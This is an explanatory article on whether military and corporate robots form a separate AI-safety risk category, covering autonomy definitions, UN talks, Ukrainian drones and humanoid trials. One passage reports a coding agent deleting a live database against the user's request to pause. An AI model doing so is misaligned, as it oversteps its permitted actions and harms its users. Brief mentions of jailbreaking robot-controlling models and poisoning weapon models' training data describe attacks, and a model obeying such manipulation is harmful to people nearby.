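# Military and corporate robots as a separate risk category in the AI safety debate

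## What are military and corporate robots, and what makes them autonomous?

A robot is a software-controlled machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, whether in the air, on the ground or at sea. Examples include small drones that carry explosive charges and the low carts that carry shelves of goods across warehouse floors. A chatbot, however capable, is not a robot, because its answers have physical effects only if a person or another machine acts on them.

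The AI safety debate has mostly concerned general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and that act mainly through text, code and networks. Large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of it, are the most familiar example. Some writers hold that machines able to drive, lift and shoot pose a different kind of risk and need their own category. Others reply that the distinction is weakening because developers have begun to build the same sort of model into these machines. Embodied AI perceives, decides and acts through a physical body. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular uses, such as controlling robots. A single system can be both, since the first term refers to how the software acts and the second to how people built it.

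Military robots include driverless supply trucks and unarmed surveillance drones as well as weapons. Corporate robots include those that companies own or run in factories and warehouses, on the streets (delivery carts, driverless taxis) and in security work. They also include robots that companies make and sell to others, and the overlap with military robots is large because armies are among the customers. The American firms Anduril and AeroVironment and the Turkish firm STM all make drones that appear below as military weapons.

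### Sensing, deciding and acting

Engineers commonly describe robot control as a loop of sensing, deciding and acting, which the software repeats many times a second. "Deciding" means only that a program computes one output rather than another, and does not imply that the machine understands anything.

A small attack drone carries a camera, motion sensors and a satellite positioning receiver. Its software uses their data to estimate the drone's location and orientation, marks objects in the camera images, gives each a label and a confidence score ("truck, 0.83"), and calculates a path. It then adjusts the speed of the rotors and, at the end of the flight, sets off the charge. A warehouse cart goes through the same cycle. A laser scanner measures the distance to everything nearby, and sensors count the turns of the wheels. The software takes a job from a central dispatching program, plots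 a route, and checks whether anything is within braking distance. The cart then drives, lifts a shelf, or stops.

The share of decisions a person makes can range from almost all to almost none. With a remotely piloted drone, the operator may make every choice about targets and force. Designers can then automate the steps one at a time: keeping the aircraft level (even cheap hobby drones do this), navigating, spotting objects, following one of them, choosing which to attack, ordering the strike, and steering the final dive. Soldiers call the part of this sequence from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain. The last control people give up is the ability to call off the attack. Warehouses automated most of their steps long ago, and nobody approves each turn a cart makes. A customer's order starts the job, software assigns it, and a worker steps in when a box has fallen across the aisle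 or somebody hits the emergency stop.

The word "autonomous" means little unless one specifies which step the machine performs without a human. The cart drives itself all day but makes no decisions of legal significance. A drone that a pilot flies by hand for nineteen minutes, but that picks its own target in the twentieth, is autonomous at the step that matters most. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) adds that function, not appearance, defines an autonomous weapon, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI at all. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters without an operator choosing among them since the early 1990s, decades before foundation models existed.

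### Where the human stands

Three phrases describe a person's role in a machine's actions. A human *in the loop* must approve each action before the machine takes it. A human *on the loop* watches and can stop the machine, which otherwise proceeds. A human *out of the loop* does not watch the machine and cannot stop it. For example, a worker who must confirm each lift a cart makes is in the loop. A worker who monitors forty carts on a screen and can press a stop button is on the loop. If the carts run with nobody supervising them, humans are out of the loop.

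Whether a human is in the loop or on it depends as much on how people run a machine as on how they built it. Anduril's Altius drones can recognize and track targets and coordinate with one another, and the company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, describes this case and cites it as evidence that autonomy is partly the owner's choice. Owners can also move the human from in the loop to on it. American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without publishing it, describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according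 to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. In the same report, a Pentagon official maintained that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is compatible with that shift only if the actions AI initiates don't count as critical decisions.

An operator who is on the loop still has little control without the time or the radio connection to intervene, as when a supervisor has two seconds to judge each of thirty alerts. This is one reason why many governments and campaigners prefer the term *meaningful human control*, the disputed standard that people must understand a weapon's use of force and be able to direct it. The United States instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this phrase requires people to decide how,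 when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to steer it by hand. American officials have deliberately left "appropriate" to vary with the weapon and the circumstances.

### The American definitions

The most influential definitions are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which specialists call Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012. In June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days. The wording below is from the 2023 version.

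An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has chosen.

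The Congressional Research Service matches these to the three positions: autonomous to out of the loop, operator-supervised to on the loop, semi-autonomous to in the loop. The match is handy but it hides something. Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, so a weapon does not stop being autonomous because somebody is watching it. (The Congressional Research Service also prints "human operator" where the 2023 text has only "operator". Sari (2026), in a legal working paper on target selection, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the judgment remains a human one either way.)

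The Department of Defense distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may by itself find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target, provided an operator chose the target or the "specific target group". Such a group must be a particular set of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of tank. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the approval from senior officials that most autonomous weapons require before development and again before use.

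The department's directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and mines. A mine comes fairly close to the literal definition of an autonomous weapon, because a soldier activates it once and it then goes off under whoever steps on it. Its exclusion shows that such definitions depend on policy and older treaties as well as engineering.

### The drone that loses its link

Suppose an operator watching video from a drone draws a box around a truck and presses a key, and the software starts following the truck. Twenty seconds later a jammer cuts the radio link, but the drone flies on and hits the truck. Was the drone an autonomous weapon?

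Under the American definition, the drone was not an autonomous weapon. The operator selected the target, and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lists steering to a selected target as one of its functions. But the link then broke, so for the last stretch of the flight nobody could watch the drone or stop it. If a child had climbed into the truck, nobody could have called off the attack. In the ordinary sense of the words, the human was by then out of the loop. This is consistent with the American classification, which depends on the operator having chosen the target, not on whether anyone could still intervene before impact.

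Some real weapons can continue an attack after losing contact with their operators. According to Just Security, earlier versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a drone that circles and then dives on its target, could pursue a selected target after losing the connection. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, small drones struck airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones carried enough AI to correct their course without a signal, identify and prioritize targets with onboard vision, and detonate on impact. People decide in advance whether a weapon will continue after the link fails. A warehouse cart that loses its network can stand still, but a drone in the air has to be programmed to land, turn back, crash or go on.

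The case gets harder if the truck passes under a bridge where three similar trucks are parked, and the software picks up whichever one best fits its stored image. The operator chose a truck, but perhaps not this one. Just Security describes the same difficulty on a larger scale. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the strike turns out to be unlawful, it is also unclear how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

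"Fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator chose. This condition is easy to meet when the missile is fired toward a lone warship on an empty sea, but it may not be when an identical missile is fired into a crowded strait.

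Outsiders can seldom check how autonomous a weapon is. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use in Libya of STM's Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had been fully autonomous. STM disputes that label and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strike missions. Without a data connection, the drones may have been chasing targets that people had already marked, or finding their own. Determining which would require knowing what the software did before the strike, and wreckage rarely reveals that. Contractors' descriptions can also be hard to rely on because, according to Just Security, contractors tend to describe products in whatever terms win contracts.

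### No agreed legal definition, but a working one

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. They now have a common description of these weapons but no binding definition. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), described one or more weapons, joined with other technology into a single working system, that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". Under that draft, a system can still fit the description if a human set the parameters of the target. The experts adopted a revised version by consensus in September 2026. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the document containing it as non-binding.

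Hours before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood the text. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, a system is judged by what it is capable of doing. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. The chair also said that a weapon is autonomous if it selects targets from within a class, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets.

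That last distinction is close to the American one, and the drone with the marked truck would probably fall outside both definitions. But the UN text uses the word "capable" where the American definition uses "intended". If the drone's software also had a mode that searches for any truck, and the army never meant to switch it on, the American wording would leave room to call the drone semi-autonomous. On the chair's reading of the UN text, the capability alone would seem to bring the drone under the definition. The UN approach is harder to evade by declaring good intentions, but it requires states to assess a capability in software that a rival will not let them inspect.

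Opinions of the result differ. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross had called the draft description workable and warned against narrowing it (ICRC, 2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that delegations had diluted the text in the last hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) makes the same complaint about the report as a whole but counts the description among its positive elements. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the description prejudges nothing. In November 2026 the parties gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, with its legal status still undecided (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

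### One task, or any task

These definitions were developed with single-task machines in mind. Engineers fix such a robot's task in advance by specifying what its sensors should look for, what states it can be in and what it does in each. Parts of the software may have learned from examples, such as the part that tells a pallet from a person, but the robot's possible actions are few enough to list. Somebody has to reprogram a warehouse cart to give it a different job.

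A robot that runs on a foundation model takes instructions in ordinary language. When a worker says "put the torn boxes by the door", the model combines those words with camera images and produces a series of movements, or a plan that a simpler and faster controller turns into movements. Engineers do not need to have written a routine for torn boxes. The robot still senses, decides and acts in a loop, but deciding now includes interpreting what counts as torn, which door the worker means, and whether to move a person's coat that is lying on top. There is no longer a list, made in advance, of everything the robot might do, which makes the design attractive but also harder to test. The firm that trains the model may also be different from the firm that builds the body. A dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly about whether the armed forces could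 use Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also harder to draw when operators give orders in ordinary language. If an operator tells an armed drone to "hit that truck", meaning one on the screen, the operator has selected the target. If the order is "hit any truck that leaves the depot", the operator has only named a class of targets, and the drone selects which trucks to hit. Under the American definition, the first attack is semi-autonomous and the second is autonomous, even though the aircraft and software are the same and the orders differ by only a few words.

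## Where are such robots already in use?

Armies and companies both use robots in large numbers, mostly for narrow, repetitive jobs. The figures are less reliable than they look, because many come from manufacturers and governments at war, and because people often repeat announcements of future robots as if the robots already existed.

### Attack drones in Ukraine

Ukraine launches up to 9,000 drones a day, according to *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a TIME report that The Independent (Uganda) reprinted with some additions. Pilots fly most of them by radio, watching video from the drone's camera. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link on the final approach, so manufacturers have added software that then takes over and steers the drone into the target, as with the marked truck above.

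The pilot of these drones chooses the target, and software flies the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described this arrangement in a March 2025 study and estimated that automatic guidance raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-enhanced. The number has probably risen a lot since. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year, though the contract doesn't establish how many are in use.

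The Independent (Uganda) reports that Ukrainian quadcopters can attack soldiers with no human in the loop once communications fail, but it cites no source. The description fits both a semi-autonomous drone that finishes an attack on a soldier its pilot has marked and an autonomous drone that searches the area and picks a soldier itself. Bondar's study supports the claim that Ukrainian units use the first kind, but there is much less public evidence for the second.

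Some companies have shown more autonomy in trials than anyone has documented in combat. In February 2026 the Californian firm Scout AI told its software where a blue enemy vehicle had last been seen. Seven AI agents then sent out air and ground vehicles, which found, identified and attacked the target without further human help. This account comes from the company itself, which was still negotiating its Pentagon contracts, worth 225 million dollars, when TIME reported the test. The American definitions fit such a system awkwardly. A lawyer could argue that it was semi-autonomous because a person had specified one particular vehicle, even though software did everything after the order.

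### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The claim that a robot has already hunted people by itself usually goes back to one short passage about the Kargu-2 in the 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo on that country. The passage concerns fighting in 2020, when forces loyal to the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, remotely piloted drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating fighters. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

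The panel established that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and that its delivery breached the embargo, but not that a Kargu-2 chose and killed a person. In the passage, the panel named no victim and described no individual strike by this drone. It also grouped the Kargu-2 with ordinary piloted drones, so a reader cannot tell which weapon hit whom. The remark about data connectivity concerns what the software allowed, not what it did on a given day. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher who helped make the passage famous, asked in a 2021 article whether a "flying killer robot" had been used in Libya and answered "quite possibly", which still seems about right.

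### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine carried out 7,495 missions with ground robots in January 2026, according to the state outlet United24, as cited in Newsbomb's Greek news report *Η Ουκρανία αναπτύσσει τα πρώτα πολεμικά ρομπότ στην ιστορία*. Most delivered ammunition, weapons and other supplies, but some robots carried Kalashnikov machine guns or explosives. Other reports give a count of over 7,000 missions for the same month, mostly for supply and evacuation, and attribute it to Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme. The two figures probably come from the same tally.

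A mission is one trip, so a cart that makes three runs to the same trench presumably counts three times. The total is about 240 missions a day, which is small next to 9,000 drone launches but far too many to call an experiment. A former Ukrainian defence minister promoted such machines under the name "Army of Robots". According to Newsbomb, Ukraine wants to reduce the number of soldiers who risk their lives at the front.

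Ukrainian units and manufacturers generally describe these vehicles as remotely controlled. An operator watches the video, picks the route and, if the vehicle is armed, fires the gun. Late in January, three wounded Russian soldiers came out of a building and surrendered to an armed ground robot, which The Independent (Uganda) likens to a small unmanned tank. If an operator was controlling it remotely, as is usual, the soldiers were surrendering to that person. A vehicle that selected its own targets would have needed software that could recognize a surrender.

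Wheeled and tracked robots suit this work. Amir (2026) reports in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots* that Ukraine is also interested in combat humanoids, but argues that costs and technical limits favour much simpler machines for now.

### The Phantom MK-1

The Phantom MK-1 is a humanoid robot that its maker, the San Francisco startup Foundation Future Industries, intends for both war and industry. Sankaet Pathak, a former fintech executive, founded the company in April 2024 with the investor Arjun Sethi and Mike LeBlanc, a Marine Corps veteran who had co-founded Cobalt Robotics, according to UA.News' *Foundation failed to pay salaries, CEO borrowed $4.6 million from company*. Later that year Foundation bought Boardwalk Robotics and based the Phantom on that company's humanoid, Alex. The robot is about 1.75 metres tall and weighs about 80 kilograms.

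LeBlanc argues for the human shape because armies already own huge stocks of guns, grenade launchers and vehicles that fit human hands and bodies. A humanoid could in principle use all of them. It could also enter places drones cannot reach, such as low bunkers.

Foundation sent two Phantoms to Ukraine in February 2026. The company called this the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theatre, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*. The US government backed the tests and Ukrainian officials took part. TIME reported that the robots supported reconnaissance near the front, while The Next Web describes logistics in hazardous areas. Pathak said in June that the testing in Ukraine included weaponization, whereas the American pilot projects let the robot handle weapons but not fire them. His remarks appear in Hiru News' *Could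 humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*, a copy of a BBC report. None of these accounts describes a Phantom firing at anyone.

The Phantom MK-1 was not ready for a battlefield. The one that the BBC's reporter saw had no battery, no protection against dust or water and no proper wrists, and it could not get up after a fall. TIME's reporters watched a Phantom collapse more than once during their visit. If a supply robot falls on a muddy track and cannot get up, a soldier has to take the risk of retrieving it. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*, which relays reporting by CNBC, concludes that the trial showed potential but also limits on real deployment. The tests pointed to a need for stronger joints, longer battery life and the ability to stand up again, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота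 Phantom MK2* (2026). In November 2026 Foundation presented a successor, the MK-2, with weather protection and motors that can lift 91 kilograms. The company plans to begin early production at the start of 2027.

#### What the Phantom decides

According to Pathak, an operator gives the Phantom a goal, such as moving supplies or mapping the inside of a building, and the robot works out its own movements and route, at least for tasks it has been trained on. Its control system, Cortex, combines two AI models. One has learned from examples of the task, and it interprets the goal and draws up a plan. The other was trained on internet videos and data from the robot's own movements, and it predicts how the surroundings will respond to each action. No outside test of his account is public.

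Foundation says that a human will authorize any use of lethal force. The Independent (Uganda) presents this as the Pentagon's rule too, but Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every shot. Foundation's chief executive, Pathak, has already named exceptions to the company's policy. He told the BBC that firing autonomously might be necessary to avoid a catastrophic outcome, and that human authorization matters less in some scenarios. In November the company repeated that a human keeps the final decision on force, but it did not rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them. The policy has not yet been tested on an armed Phantom in combat.

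#### Contracts and production

News reports have often credited Foundation with $24 million in research contracts from the US Army, Navy and Air Force. The contracts seem to be real, but Foundation does not appear to have won them itself. When WIRED asked for details, the company described two contracts that it had inherited from Boardwalk and three that came through the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, a non-profit in Florida. IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal* reached the same conclusion in November. In September, Tangermann's *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (2026) still described a contract that the company had "recently signed". The research contracts show that the Pentagon wants to study humanoids, which it has done on and off since at least 2012, but they do not commit it to buying any.

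The gap between the number of robots planned and the number rolled out is even wider. OODA Loop's *AI-powered soldiers* reported an early target of 10,000 units within the following year. TIME reported an eventual aim of 30,000 a year, and by June Pathak was telling the BBC he wanted to make at least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots For War And Work* puts the figure at up to 50,000 robots by the same date, each leased for around 100,000 dollars a year. In September 2026, Pathak said the company had rolled out about ten.

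Money is the more immediate obstacle. Foundation had raised 11 million dollars from investors, according to *S. Korean firm plans $150 mil. lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. It missed its payroll on 30 October. By late November employees had not been paid since the middle of October and had lost their health insurance, according to IBTimes UK's *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance*. The South Korean conglomerate Base Group confirmed that it was considering an investment, which Pathak put at 150 million dollars in emails to staff. He called the payroll problem "a timing issue, not an existential one". He may be right, but Foundation will not soon be building 40,000 humanoids a year if it cannot pay its engineers.

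#### What roboticists think

Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at the Florida institute, once advised Boardwalk and sees value in robots that take risks in place of soldiers. But he says that a human shape gives a false impression of human ability, and that these systems cannot yet handle open-ended uncertainty, such as having to jump through a window of unknown height, land on uneven ground and find their way through an unfamiliar building. Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer and professor emeritus at MIT, told WIRED that humanoids will need more than a decade to work reliably in complex, unfamiliar places. In his experience, a solid laboratory demonstration comes at least ten years before initial deployment.

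Others expect combat use sooner. Colby Adcock, who runs Scout AI and sits on the board of the humanoid maker Figure AI, said it was "probably a couple years" away. One roboticist who knows Foundation told WIRED anonymously that he or she was surprised armies had not fielded such machines already, since soldiers still die going first through a door. That danger explains why an army would want the robot, but it does much less to address Griffin's and Brooks's doubts about whether the robot could do the job.

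### Factories, warehouses and streets

Companies operate robots in far larger numbers than the Phantom. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports in the 2025 edition of *World Robotics* that about 4.66 million industrial robots were at work worldwide in 2024. Factories installed 542,000 that year, more than half of them in China. Most are arms that weld, lift or assemble. An engineer decides what the arm will do, and the arm repeats it, sometimes using a camera to correct for a part that is slightly out of place. The number of robots is therefore a poor measure of how many decisions they make.

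Warehouse robots make more decisions on their own. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed a million robots across more than 300 sites. The company says its mobile robots work much like the carts described earlier, with central software coordinating their routes and workers picking and packing many of the goods.

Robotaxis make harder decisions, and they operate around people who never agreed to work alongside them. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported in February 2026 that it was providing over 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. A recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 of its vehicles, which gives a rough idea of the fleet's size. The car chooses its speed, its lane and when to turn. Waymo says that remote staff can respond when a car requests help, for example by indicating which way around a blocked road is open, but that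 the car's software keeps driving. Tesla's rival service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car, so every vehicle had a human on the loop at that stage.

Security robots are less independent than they look. The American firm Knightscope sells a wheeled patrol robot that steers itself and streams video, but people decide whether anything in the video needs a response. In 2023, New York's police began a trial of one in the Times Square subway station, which ended within months. Officers accompanied the robot on its rounds.

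Shipment figures for corporate humanoid robots are a poor measure of how much companies use them. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, with Chinese firms in the lead, but many went to laboratories, exhibitions and developers. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in January 2026 that the company's Optimus robots were not yet doing material work in its factories. Dean Fankhauser, whose firm Robozaps runs a marketplace for humanoids, told the BBC that today's commercial models can barely handle warehouse packing. Figure AI, however, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Their only job there was placing sheet-metal parts in a fixture for welding, and engineers had chosen the job and laid out the workstation in advance.

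## How does their risk differ from that of general-purpose AI?

People who favour a separate category usually argue first that robots can injure people directly. A robot in a car plant that misjudges a distance can break a worker's arm, while an equally bad mistake by a chatbot hurts nobody until somebody acts on it. Supporters add that robots take time and money to build, that some are designed to hurt people, and that different laws already apply to them.

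| | Military robots | Corporate robots | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harm is done | Explosives, gunfire, collisions | Collisions, crushing, recording of people nearby | Text, code and network access; physical harm needs a person or another machine |
| Is harm the intended function? | Yes for weapons, no for supply and scouting robots | No | No |
| How fast can it be copied? | Software in minutes, bodies only as fast as factories build them | Same | Minutes, given spare computing power |
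| What limits its numbers? | Parts, money, explosives, pilots | Parts, money, suitable workplaces, permits | Chips and electricity |
| Can it be recalled or patched? | Usually before launch; not after launch if the link fails | Usually, by software update or physical recall | Yes on the company's own servers; no once anyone can download it |
| Who is exposed? | Enemy fighters, civilians nearby, the army's own troops | Workers, passengers, passers-by | Users, and anyone reachable through a network or another person |
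| Which law applies? | Law of armed conflict, national military policy | Machinery, traffic, aviation, workplace and liability law | EU AI Act, new state laws in California and New York |

### What lies behind the comparison

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) points out that software without a body can cause harm, for example by misreading a goal, but not directly in the physical world. People therefore have a chance to notice a mistake before it causes physical harm. A pharmacist may catch a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer, but nobody checks a surgical robot's cut before it reaches the patient. Software agents weaken this contrast because they act before anyone has read their output. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*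 (2026). Physical harm is still harder to undo on average, since a company can restore a database from a backup but a surgeon can't fully restore a crushed hand. However, a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital can also kill people.

Weapons are meant to cause harm, so "safe" means something different for them. A robotic warehouse cart is safe if it never injures anyone, while a safe weapon injures only the people its user may lawfully attack, and only when ordered. AI companies commonly train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but an army can't simply adopt that safeguard, because it wants the weapon to attack on a lawful order and yet spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Weapons also have to work against an enemy who is trying to make them fail. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, warns that adversaries could tamper with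 a model's training data or manipulate it into ignoring its safeguards, so that the weapon endangers people it should protect. Hackers and pranksters also target corporate robots, but these robots seldom face an opponent with a state's budget.

The biggest difference between software and robots is how easily they can be copied. A company with spare chips can start another copy of a language model in minutes, but every additional robot needs motors, batteries and sensors, which is one reason Foundation has rolled out so few of the humanoids it planned. At least 700 million people now use leading AI systems every week, or about 150 for every industrial robot at work in the world, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that more than 100 experts helped produce.

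Small drones are much less scarce than humanoid robots. If Ukraine kept up its highest reported rate of 9,000 launches a day for a year, it would launch about 3.3 million drones, six times the number of industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable because most attack drones fly only once, but they show that the need to manufacture each machine limits the number of humanoids far more than the number of quadcopters. Manufacturing also doesn't limit how fast mistakes spread, since one software update can put the same fault into every machine in a fleet overnight. If the machines then all fail together, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

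How easily a system can be recalled varies more within general-purpose AI than between general-purpose AI and robots. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for every user at once. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, nobody can recall the copies, as Bengio and colleagues note. Corporate robots fall in between. Waymo recalled its robotaxis by updating their software. An army can update a drone in its depot, but not one that has lost its link on the way to a target. Armies may also reject any remote switch that would let a manufacturer disable their weapons, since an enemy who discovered it could ground the whole fleet. A drone at least stops when its battery runs out, while a downloaded model works for as long as somebody has a computer to run it on.

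A robot can injure only people within its physical reach, such as those in a warehouse cart's aisle or on a robotaxi's route, whereas general-purpose AI can harm someone on another continent. Since April 2025, for instance, the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI-generated voices to pose as senior American officials and obtain money or access to accounts. However, the people exposed to robots have often had less choice about the risk. Warehouse workers have at least taken the job and had some training, but neither pedestrians who share the road with robotaxis nor civilians near the front agreed to be exposed.

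Armies must follow the law of armed conflict, including the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians, and their own governments' policies, such as the US Directive 3000.09. Companies that make or run robots face rules written for machines and vehicles. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, makes a company legally responsible in place of the driver while a car drives itself. Developers of general-purpose AI face newer laws, including the EU AI Act, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. The same model could therefore come under different rules in a chatbot, a delivery robot and a drone.

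### Twelve risks, and how many a chatbot shares

Perlo and colleagues list twelve risks of embodied AI and sort them into physical, informational, economic and social risks. Most of the twelve also apply to chatbots.

The physical risks are deliberate and accidental harm. People can "jailbreak" language models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards, and researchers have shown that this also works on robots controlled by such models. A jailbroken robot could run into people or set off explosives, whereas a jailbroken chatbot produces forbidden text. As examples of accidents, the paper describes a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it does not understand what will happen next, and a group of robots that runs people over while trying to get out of a traffic jam.

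The informational risks are loss of privacy and misinformation. Chatbots pose both, since they sometimes reveal personal details from their training data and they invent facts. A robot makes the privacy problem worse because it can move. Unlike a security camera, which watches one spot, a household robot can carry cameras, microphones and touch sensors from room to room and follow the person it is recording. The case for a special misinformation risk is weaker. Perlo and colleagues imagine a home robot that feeds its owner the model developer's propaganda, but a smart speaker could do the same. Their other example, a robot that misidentifies an object and then builds a dangerous plan around the mistake, is more persuasive, but the harm in that case is physical.

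The paper lists lost jobs, greater inequality and the concentration of power as economic risks. Chatbots mainly threaten office work and robots mainly threaten manual work, so if both improved together, workers who lost one kind of job to AI would have fewer other jobs to move into. The paper also argues that robots could bring their owners exceptional returns, because human strength and energy limit essential tasks such as growing food and building shelter. The owners might then gain political power too, to the point where robots could play a part in a coup.

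The social risks of robots are discrimination, unclear liability, lack of transparency and trust, unhealthy attachment to machines, and the transformation of society. Chatbots already discriminate, and people form attachments to them, but robots can do damage faster. If a peacekeeping robot treats people differently because of their skin colour, it may injure someone before anyone can appeal against its decision.

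By this count, a chatbot directly poses ten of the twelve risks in some form and can contribute indirectly to the other two. Perlo and colleagues say that many of the risks extend those of AI without a body. Their survey of American, British and EU policy also found that for five of the twelve risks (job losses, inequality, concentrated power, attachment and the transformation of society), rules are seriously lacking for traditional robots, self-driving cars and software agents alike. A special category for robots would do little to fill those gaps. A government that has no plan for displaced workers needs one whether they lost office jobs or warehouse jobs. The taxonomy supports separate treatment mainly for physical harm and for surveillance by machines that move.

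The paper's classification is less useful for weapons because the paper mainly discusses civilian robots. It puts lethal drones under "purposeful or malicious harm", together with hijacked consumer robots. But an army that uses a weapon as designed poses a different problem from a criminal who hijacks somebody else's robot dog. Better security would stop the criminal, whereas the army's attack has to be judged by whether it was lawful.

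### Where institutions draw the line

Governments have long discussed autonomous weapons and chatbots in separate forums. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, they have paid more attention to military AI in general since 2023, both at the UN and at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, alongside the CCW talks on autonomous weapons.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), written by experts whom governments asked to assess general-purpose AI, accepted this division. It left out "narrow" AI, which developers train for a very limited task. It mentioned lethal autonomous weapons as one military use of narrow AI and said that other forums dealt with the subject. This exclusion was reasonable as long as weapons ran on narrow AI.

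Two years later the boundary seems less clear, because Bengio and colleagues now count robotics models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, as a type of general-purpose AI. Yet none of their report's eight risk sections is devoted to robots or autonomous weapons. The sections cover crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, unreliability, loss of control, the labour market, human autonomy, and biological and chemical weapons that people might build with a model's advice. Civilian robots probably have no section because the technology was not ready, a reason that will no longer apply if the robots improve. The report uses evidence published before December 2025, and it lists useful robotic work, such as household chores, among the tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not yet do.

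The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, drew a different boundary in November 2026. Its experts count robots as frontier AI if they are built on the most capable models. The experts exclude military uses, although they call these an important part of AI safety governance. Their approach would therefore cover a warehouse humanoid that runs on a frontier model, but not the same humanoid armed with a rifle for military use.

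The leading AI companies have concentrated on what a model knows and what it can do on a computer. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework tracked risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covered similar risks and added manipulation and models that work against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's 2025 policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. None of the three companies set a threshold for controlling robots or choosing military targets. Anthropic has since reorganized its policy around a safety roadmap and risk reports, which are also central to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), so the 2025 thresholds no longer fully describe what it assesses.

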